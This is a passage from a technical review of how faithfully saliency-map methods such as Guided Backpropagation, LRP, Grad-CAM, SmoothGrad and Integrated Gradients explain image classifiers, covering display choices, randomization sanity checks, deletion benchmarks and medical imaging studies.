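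$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij}h_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{kj}h_k)}\; r_j$$

Each step back multiplies a vector by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The starting point then affects only the map's brightness and perhaps its sign, and most displays rescale the brightness.

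Suppose each layer has two units. As relevance passes backward, the first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% and 60%. One layer down, the split is 0.70 to 0.30 if all the relevance starts in the first unit, and 0.40 to 0.60 if it all starts in the second. After five layers, the splits are 0.572 to 0.428 and 0.570 to 0.430, so opposite starting points lead to nearly the same map.

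Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it, so two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular through any number of layers.

Sixt and colleagues tested this effect in real networks by sending pairs of random vectors back from a late layer and measuring how closely they aligned. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The main exception was DeepLIFT. It compares the network's activity on the image with its activity on a reference image, and it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other on the way back. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT lost information like the others.

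LRP also has settings that give some weight to negative contributions. With enough weight, the maps stopped converging but became rather noisy. So in LRP, a setting that made the map cleaner also removed information about the class.

Some researchers use a simpler rule for the last layers and keep the modified rule for the rest. In VGG-16, this let the last layers change the coarse brightness of different areas, but Sixt and colleagues found that the fine detail within each area stayed much the same. The fine detail makes the map look sharp, so a viewer could easily mistake it for evidence about the class.

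They suggest several reasons why few people had noticed. When a map looks strange, it is easy to blame the network. The standard test photographs mostly contain one kind of object, so nobody sees that the map for a cat would have served equally well for a dog. They also point out that the modified methods mostly highlight contours, even though other researchers had found that image networks rely more on texture than on shape.

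The rank-1 argument does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, because the backward ReLU makes its backward pass nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single explanation for both cases. It shows that Guided Backpropagation, the $z^+$ rule and some related methods all filter out terms that would pull the map away from the input. For a random network with one hidden layer, it proves that any method that filters this way approximately reproduces the input. The network's weights need not be Gaussian, as long as their distribution favours no direction.

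Zheng and colleagues judge the map more favorably than Nie and colleagues did, and think it displays the information in the input that the network used. This may be partly true of a trained network, whose filters select some patches over others. But their theorem also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so a resemblance to the photograph can't show that the map identifies what mattered.

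Sharper maps can be misleading on brain scans. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks to predict measurements that depended on a single brain region. They confirmed this dependence by blanking out the region and retraining, which made the predictions almost worthless. LRP maps sometimes looked sharper than Grad-CAM's, but they highlighted areas far beyond the region, often on both sides of the brain. LRP did better on large, high-contrast shapes such as the fluid-filled ventricles, as expected of a method that partly copies the image. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that a network may need the rest of the brain for comparison, so some of the scores outside the region could be genuine.

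### Signs and extreme values

The display can also change the picture, even when the network and the attribution scores stay the same. Smilkov and colleagues called the choice of colours for the scores "surprisingly nuanced" and found that it could strongly affect a viewer's impression.

Many displays use the absolute value of each score, which removes the sign. Scores of $(4, -4, 1)$ and $(-4, 4, -1)$ both become $(4, 4, 1)$, although the two networks respond to every pixel in opposite ways. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that unsigned maps looked clearer on ImageNet because the sign can reflect an object's colour rather than its importance. For example, brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, but brightening a dark ball on a bright background makes it stand out less.

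That is a good reason to drop the sign if the viewer only wants to know where the network is sensitive, but not if part of the image counted against the class. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, found that negative scores usually lie next to positive ones along the same edge, so hiding them loses little. Occasionally, though, a whole feature is negative. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and dropping the negative scores only if they prove redundant.

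Maps that drop the sign of each score can also make different networks look alike. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) compared Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits from a trained network and from one with scrambled weights. The absolute scores had a rank correlation of nearly 1, while the signed scores had a correlation of about 0.

Capping the extreme scores also loses information. Take scores of 100, 50, 4 and 2. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, they become 255, 128, 10 and 5, and the last two are practically invisible. With a cap at 20, they become 255, 255, 51 and 26. The last two are now visible, but the first two look equally important, even though one score is twice the other.

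Capping the highest scores in a map is often worth the detail it loses. In a map of a fireboat, Sundararajan and colleagues found that an uncapped display showed little more than the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7% of the total score. In the smallest set of pixels that held 75% of the total, the highest score was about 25 times the lowest. A cap at the 99th percentile reduced this ratio to 5 and removed only the ranking among the top 1% of pixels.

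Yet when five ophthalmologists compared two displays of the same scores for 87 images of the retina, they preferred the uncapped display about two to one. The other display capped scores at the 95th percentile and set the lowest 30% to zero. The uncapped display missed important features more often, but the capped one highlighted more that the doctors considered irrelevant.

A feature that is irrelevant to a doctor may still affect the network's output. One capped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the retinal image, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect the network had learned to associate certain cameras with certain diagnoses. A display that hid the notch would look more sensible but conceal the fault.

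### Multiplying by the photograph

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so edges in the photograph can appear in the map. Suppose a row of two black and two white pixels has brightness $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ and gradient $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. The product is $(0, 0, 2, 2)$, which has a sharp edge where the photograph has one, even though the network is equally sensitive to all four pixels.

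Smilkov and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the input image gave simpler and sharper maps, but they could not tell how much of the sharpness came from the image itself. Because the product does measure each pixel's contribution to the output, they printed maps both with and without the multiplication.

Just as gradient times input can't highlight black pixels, Integrated Gradients can't highlight pixels that match its baseline. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map. In their medical example, a patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, so the method gives blood sugar no importance, even though that level would be fatal. Changing the baseline colour only moves the problem to another colour. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids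 missing one particular colour, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, and therefore fine detail and edges.

Even the choice of numbers that represent black and white can change a map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares pairs of networks with identical weights and predictions. The second network's inputs are all shifted by a constant, and its bias, a fixed number added to the sum, compensates for the shift. Suppose a black pixel and a white pixel are coded as $(0, 1)$ and the score is $2x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$. Gradient times input gives $(0, 2)$. Now add 1 to both pixels and subtract 4 from the score. The score is still 2, but the map becomes $(2, 4)$, so the black pixel now has a nonzero contribution solely because the coding changed.

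Sundararajan and Taly measured how much similarity between maps the image alone can create. They made two maps of the same handwritten digit by multiplying its pixels by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The absolute values of the maps had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with black pixels excluded. Including black pixels raises the correlation much further, because they are zero in both maps and fill about 80% of a typical digit image.

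### Blurring and thresholding

A blur replaces each pixel's score with the average of that score and its neighbours' scores. If the blur averages three pixels at a time, the row $(0, 0, 9, 0, 0)$ becomes $(0, 3, 3, 3, 0)$. The blurred row no longer shows exactly which pixel had the high score, and two pixels that scored zero now score 3. SmoothGrad gathers new information about the model by running it on noisy copies of the input, but blurring a finished map adds none.

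The order of blurring and taking absolute values also matters. An edge might produce the row $(0, 6, -6, 0)$. Blurring first gives $(2, 0, 0, -2)$, and the absolute values are $(2, 0, 0, 2)$, so the two pixels that had all the importance are now zero. Taking absolute values first gives $(0, 6, 6, 0)$, which blurs to $(2, 4, 4, 2)$, so those two pixels still have the highest values. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values first because they wanted to know where the signal was, not its sign.

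Thresholding sets every score below a cutoff to zero. If four pixels score 52, 51, 49 and 48, a cutoff of 50 leaves $(52, 51, 0, 0)$, so only two of four nearly equal pixels still seem to matter. The map looks much crisper and its Gini index rises from 0.02 to 0.50, but thresholding adds no information about the network.

Published thresholds can be severe. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) adopts an earlier recipe to improve the look of its maps. It sets everything below the 80th percentile to a floor and everything above the 99th to a ceiling, so four-fifths of the pixels look the same. Siegel and colleagues kept only the top 1% of scores in their brain scans. They had a better justification, because they knew where the signal was, tried five thresholds and chose the one that located the signal best in nearly all cases. The ranking of the methods hardly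 depended on the choice. Someone explaining an ordinary network can't check a threshold this way, because they don't know where the signal is.

Other clean-up steps fill small holes in the map and delete stray specks. Sundararajan and colleagues used both, and also outlined the highest-scoring areas. They warn that tidying the map makes it less faithful if the network relies on a texture that looks like noise, which it might. They advise controlling these steps separately.

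They then asked the ophthalmologists to compare outlines with the capped maps on 51 images. The doctors again preferred the outlines by about two to one, even though the outlines missed important features more often. In 31 of the 36 cases where the doctors preferred the capped map, one reason was that the outline missed features. This is nearly a direct test of the preference for clean pictures, because both displays used the same scores. But outlines also leave the retina visible, which helps with diagnosis, so tidiness may not be the only reason the doctors preferred them.

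### Enlarging a coarse map

Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid holds 196 scores, and enlarging it to 224 by 224 spreads them over 50,176 pixels. Interpolation usually fills the gaps. Between neighbouring cells with scores of 0 and 8, it might insert 2, 4 and 6, values that the network never produced.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) had already raised Zhang and Günther's objection that each cell responds to a wide area of the image. *F-CAM* (2021) adds that interpolation ignores colour and texture and so draws unreliable boundaries. It trains an extra network to enlarge the map using the statistics of the photograph. This achieved its aim of locating objects more accurately, but the new map's boundaries come partly from the photograph rather than the classifier, which matters when the map is used as an explanation.

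Guided Grad-CAM is a common shortcut to a sharper map. According to *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review, it gains resolution by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. If three neighbouring pixels have Grad-CAM scores of 0.8 and Guided Backpropagation scores of 0, 5 and 0, the products are 0, 4 and 0. The combined map gets its coarse position from Grad-CAM and its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, which partly reproduces the photograph.

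Grad-CAM loses information even before the enlargement, because it averages the gradient over each feature map before using it as a weight (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with activity 2, and the gradients are 3 and −1. The cells contribute 6 and −2 to the score. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient, 1, and gives both cells a value of 2, so it highlights a cell that lowered the score.

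Draelos and Carin propose multiplying cell by cell and skipping the averaging. For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, they prove that their maps highlight only places that raised the score. In their experiments, Grad-CAM's maps were often bigger and rounder, and a viewer might well have found them tidier.

Comparing coarse and fine maps can also mislead, because they usually come from different layers. Rao (2022) argues in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that a fair comparison applies every method at the same layer.

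### Laying it over the photograph

The last step is to show the map together with the image. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) multiplies the photograph's brightness by the scores, so the photograph shows through where the scores are high. If two pixels with brightness 200 and 20 both have a score of 0.5, they appear as 100 and 10, and all the contrast between them comes from the photograph. The article displays gradient times input this way, so the photograph contributes twice, once in the scores and again in the display. Sundararajan and colleagues instead lay coloured scores over a grey copy of the image, which distinguishes the two by colour but still hides some of the original.

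Most displays also stretch each map to fill the whole colour scale, so scores of $(0.001, 0.002)$ look exactly like scores of $(10, 20)$. Sundararajan and Taly note that this removes a useful warning from Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the change in the network's output. If the total is close to zero, the method has very little to explain, but a stretched map can still look vivid.

These steps can combine to erase the difference between two networks. Take a photograph of five pixels with brightness $(0, 0, 5, 1, 1)$:

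| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2, 1, 2, −1) | (−1, 4, −2, −1, 2) |
| Multiply by the photograph | (0, 0, 5, 2, −1) | (0, 0, −10, −1, 2) |
| Take absolute values | (0, 0, 5, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 10, 1, 2) |
| Divide by the largest score | (0, 0, 1, 0.4, 0.2) | (0, 0, 1, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Remove scores below 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

The finished maps are identical and as crisp as a map can be. They correctly show that the third pixel makes the largest contribution in both networks. But the maps don't show that this pixel raises the score in network A and lowers it in network B. They also leave out the pixel to which each network is most sensitive, the first for A and the second for B, because those pixels are black.

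## Do the methods with the sharpest maps fail tests of faithfulness?

Two different networks might produce the same map, so an obvious test of an attribution method is to change the network and see whether the map changes. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps are among the sharpest, fails the best-known version of this test. But it does better on some other tests, and several methods with noisy maps have also done badly.

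### Scrambling the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two randomization tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in steps, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original. They ran this test in 17 stages on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also ran it on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing.

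Scrambling a network's weights destroys what it learned, so a map of what it learned should change. When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights, maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how many layers they scrambled. This fits the proof that Guided Backpropagation redraws the input in a random network. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because it uses Guided Backpropagation.

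Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several stages of scrambling the network. Someone looking at the maps would have had no reason to suspect that the network had changed. But the signed scores were soon in a very different order. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and the correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

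In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, and their Grad-CAM maps broke into more separate pieces. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they would have looked like sensible explanations.

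Some of the resemblance to the photograph comes from the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random 3-by-3-pixel filter, whose outputs pass through ReLUs and are then summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearest ReLUs are on. In a uniform area the same ones are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so even the plain gradient can trace outlines in a network that has learned nothing.

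Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how the maps are compared. When measured by structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Static passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that another kind of test gives nearly the opposite ranking. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they took the 30 patches with the highest average scores in each map, replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

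They trace part of the disagreement to noise. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two independent patches of static have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A "method" that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradient maps resemble static, so they may owe some of their success to their noise.

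Scrambling the top layers also leaves a lot intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose that one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed a unit with random weights. A theorem proved by Binder and colleagues implies that when the stronger group's input to that unit is positive, the weaker group's input is larger in only about 3% of random draws. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer in one such network, its 1,000 class scores remained correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

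They recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check, never to rank the methods that pass. They do not dispute that changing the network's behaviour should change the explanation.

The two results for Guided Backpropagation are compatible. Blurring parts of a photograph tests whether those parts matter to the class the network predicted. If the photograph contains one object, a map that finds the object will do well, even if the method would produce the same map for every other class. Guided Backpropagation may therefore be reasonably good at showing where in an image a network responds, but poor at showing why it predicted one class rather than another.

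Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the test images rather than the methods. When a handwritten digit is the only object in an image, an untrained network's map might highlight it, and a correct map of a trained network should too. If the two maps look alike, the method is not necessarily at fault.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the right map would differ from an untrained network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation's maps highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient's maps did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason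 to prefer either method based on these tests.

This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on training. But Yona and Greenfeld present example maps that readers must compare by eye, a practice the original tests were meant to replace. Their experiment also compares different networks, so it doesn't show whether the map for a single network changes with the class being explained.

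Failing a randomization check can still count against a method, but passing one is little evidence in its favour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise treats both randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. A failure is informative if the correct map should have changed. Guided Backpropagation's failure on Inception v3 meets this standard fairly well, because its maps stayed the same even after every layer was randomized, when no trained lower layers were left to preserve anything. The evidence from Nie and colleagues that its maps hardly differ between classes doesn't involve randomizing layers.

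### Randomization tests on vision transformers

Most of this work used convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the photograph into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Researchers who develop explanation methods for these models now often run the randomization test themselves. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that scrambling the model destroyed its maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which modifies the transformer to make it easier to explain, also found large changes. A method that drew random dots would pass this test too, so these results rule out only one fault, which is that the maps stay the same when the model is scrambled.

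The result also depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled a transformer completely and compared the maps from before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. Scrambling completely changed how the model's built-in explanation ranked patches. The rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance alone would give 0.10. The cosine was still 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but smooth maps with no negative scores always have a lot in common. Integrated Gradients had a cosine of 0.628, but the difference between the two scores reflects the texture of the maps more than their faithfulness.

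Researchers have begun to adjust the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers instead of working down from the top, so it doesn't always scramble the lower layers last.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

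Another approach is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how much worse the network does. But a photograph full of grey holes looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network may fail because of the holes themselves rather than the loss of the deleted pixels.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this is. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

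Hooker and colleagues' test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks from scratch after each deletion. They ranked the pixels in every training and test image by estimated importance and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. If a method finds the pixels that matter, the new networks should do badly. The team tested 18 estimators on three sets of photographs (Birdsnap, Food-101 and ImageNet) and trained five networks for each condition.

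They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They ranked the useless features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early as features were removed, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained after each removal, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

They also used two model-independent controls, random pixels and an edge filter. The table gives the retrained networks' percent accuracy after 90% of the pixels were deleted. Lower numbers are better for the method.

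| Pixels deleted first | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random pixels | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 47.71 | 69.19 | 64.93 |

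None of the three basic methods beat random deletion or the edge filter. Classic SmoothGrad made the plain gradient worse, raising accuracy from 56.08 to 65.02% on Birdsnap and from 78.36 to 83.14% on Food-101. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared scores, and VarGrad, which measures their variance, far outperformed the controls.

There are exceptions at smaller deletions. With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random deletion on all three datasets (58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap, for example). It also did better than the plain gradient, whose maps are noisier. Adding SmoothGrad improved Guided Backpropagation, and the combination beat random deletion on all three datasets at both 10% and 30%.

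The basic methods' poor results also have a partly technical cause. ROAR ranked the signed scores, so with scores of 5, 1, 0 and −6 it would delete the −6 pixel last. Once 90% of the pixels are deleted, the ones left are those with the most negative scores, which may be very important to the network. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Many displays drop the sign, so the results for squared scores better reflect the maps people usually see.

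### What deletion tests reward

ROAR can reject a correct map because it tests a new network, not the one that the map explains. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map ranks the first feature highest. But if that feature is deleted, a new network can learn to use the second and lose no accuracy, which ROAR would count against the map.

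The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

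The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the holes alone and no image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes deleted pixels hard to see. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

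With the old filling, deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first produced unrelated rankings of eight methods (correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61. The rankings barely changed when Rong and colleagues skipped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

After this correction, the version of Integrated Gradients with classic SmoothGrad went from worst to best among four variants when the most important pixels were deleted first. Plain Guided Backpropagation still did badly in both orders of deletion. The result of a deletion test can thus depend on how the deleted pixels are filled in, which has nothing to do with how well the map describes the network.

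*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found a bias directly relevant to crispness. The study deleted 90% of each photograph in a set of 200 bird species, without using a model to choose the pixels. A retrained network still scored 62% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% when they formed a single random rectangle of the same area. A rectangle can remove a whole bird, while scattered holes leave enough pixels to guess the rest.

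They then blurred saliency maps before running the test. Although blurring a finished map adds no information about the network, it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across the unblurred maps, a measure of fragmentation in the deleted area accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

A map can even score higher after losing all its information about the network. Song and colleagues prove this with a two-pixel image whose label is the value of the first pixel. Suppose the map marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others. Deleting the marked pixel then removes the information about the label only when the map marks the first pixel. Changing every map to mark the first pixel raises the score, because the deletion now always removes that information, but the map no longer distinguishes between networks.

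ROAR and ROAD therefore favour methods that concentrate their scores on connected regions, which is one part of crispness, whether or not those regions matter to the network. This bias probably hurts the results of methods that trace thin lines, such as Guided Backpropagation, so the tests may exaggerate how unfaithful those methods are. SmoothGrad's better result under ROAD could also be partly due to smoother masks.

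### Newer deletion tests

Researchers have since applied deletion tests to vision transformers and to multimodal models, which process both images and text. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) cut each image into 196 patches, blanked them in order of importance, then repeated this in reverse order. A larger difference between the two results means a better map. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.38 for the paper's own method, 0.37 for AGCAM, 0.34 for LRP, and 0.27 for attention rollout, which traces how the patches attend to one another. Because the test removes whole patches, sharp detail inside a patch can't affect a map's score.

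*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) made maps for single words in multimodal models' answers. On Qwen2-VL-2B, a small multimodal model, deleting the 10% of pixels ranked highest by the paper's own method lowered the word's log probability by 1.21, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 for two other methods. The paper's method also did best at small deletions on the other three models.

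In both papers the winning method was the one the paper introduced, and neither paper compared sharp maps with blurry ones. Both also blanked parts of the image without retraining the network, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured this problem in *AttributionLab*, where they knew which pixels mattered. When unfamiliar colours made their network behave unpredictably, the ranking of methods by a deletion test had a correlation of only 0.47 with the true ranking. For an insertion test, which adds pixels instead, it was 0.02. When unfamiliar colours had no effect, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.42. The same concern applies to Guided Backpropagation's good result with blurred patches, though blurring is gentler than blanking.

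### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance what the network has to use. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds could help a network predict them. They altered only the photographs with a positive label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness or hue. A network could predict the labels well only by using the altered region.

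About 70 of Zhou and colleagues' 100 networks scored over 95%, so nearly all the importance should have fallen inside the region. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, and two methods that measure the effect of removing parts of an image, LIME and SHAP. No method's scores consistently fell there. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the total inside the region when it covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

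They also varied how visible the alteration was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, but the other combinations showed no consistent trend. The effect of visibility matters because people most need help with cues they would not notice themselves. Watermarks were easier to detect when present than when absent, although a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class.

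Both smooth and noisy methods fell short here, and the sharpest method, Guided Backpropagation, was not among the five tested. The test is fair even if a network uses only a corner of the watermark, because a correct map would still put its scores inside the region. But the planted cues are artificial, and a method might do better or worse on the cues that real networks pick up.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally. They scored each map from 0 to 1, combining how much of its importance falls on relevant pixels with how many of the relevant pixels it highlights, and set the pass mark at 0.5.

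Most results depended on the settings. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the true background, a very dark grey (20 on a scale of 255). LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, passed or failed depending on which program drew them. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. Grad-CAM passed, but only on positive evidence and against a blurred version of the correct answer, which Zhang and colleagues used to allow for the coarseness of its maps.

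The Integrated Gradients result is the most useful for choosing between variants. The same formula failed with one baseline and passed with another, although someone looking at the original photograph could hardly see the difference. Nobody knows the right baseline for ordinary photographs, and a cleaner map doesn't prove that the chosen baseline is right.

### Maps of chest X-rays

Medical researchers often compare saliency maps with what doctors mark. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16, with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford. The map peaked inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16. Radiologists who marked one representative point for each finding landed inside the outline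 88.8% of the time.

The rates varied with the hospital and the disease. For DenseNet-121, they fell to 32.7% on X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam, but reached 96.4% for enlarged hearts on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the internal test images. An enlarged heart covers a large area in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map that always highlighted the same spot near the middle would probably score well too.

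*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists instead of outlines. On one measure, Grad-CAM's maps agreed with a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did.

These studies mainly measure plausibility. If a map misses the disease, the network may have used something else, such as a hospital's marker on the film. The brain-scan study by Siegel and colleagues is better evidence about faithfulness, and in it the sharper LRP maps extended far beyond the known region. The chest X-ray studies mainly tested Grad-CAM, which is coarse, so they can't show whether a sharper method would have been more faithful.

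### Sharp methods as a group

The case against sharp maps rests on fewer independent methods than it seems. Guided Grad-CAM contains Guided Backpropagation, so their two failures under scrambling amount to nearly one result. The versions of LRP whose maps hardly depend on the class suppress negative signals, as Guided Backpropagation does. These results are good evidence against methods that discard negative signals, at least for explaining what a network has learned or why it preferred one class, but much weaker evidence about methods that produce sharp maps in other ways.

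Methods with less sharp maps don't succeed as a group either. The plain gradient passes the scrambling test, but so would random noise, and it did worse than choosing pixels at random in ROAR's main results and missed planted cues. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth but not sharp, did comparatively well in the scrambling test and in *AttributionLab*, but it also missed planted cues and many findings on X-rays.

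None of these studies measured the crispness of many variants and compared it with a trustworthy measure of faithfulness. Song and colleagues came closest, but the strong relationship they found was with a benchmark that rewards unbroken shapes for their own sake. The tests therefore justify distrusting particular sharp methods, especially Guided Backpropagation, but they don't show that sharper maps are generally less faithful. Always picking the sharpest map is still risky, because most software libraries include Guided Backpropagation and its map will often be the sharpest.

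## When is a cleaner map also a more faithful one?

Guided Backpropagation produces clean-looking maps by discarding negative signals, and SmoothGrad does so by averaging many gradients. Averaging can remove either error or information, depending on what the speckle in a plain gradient map is.

### Is the speckle an error?

Suppose a score depends on one pixel, $S(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$. The sine term never moves the score by more than 0.1, so over large distances the score rises about as much as $x$ does. But the slope is $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. At $x = 0.628$ the slope is about 11, which predicts that darkening the pixel by 0.5 will lower the score by 5.5. The score actually falls by 0.47. Averaging the slope over noisy copies of $x$ with $\sigma = 0.05$ gives almost exactly 1, which predicts a fall of 0.5.

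With enough copies, the average is itself an exact gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output is the original network's average score over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad therefore estimates a well-defined quantity, but that quantity describes the blurred network and may not describe the original as accurately.

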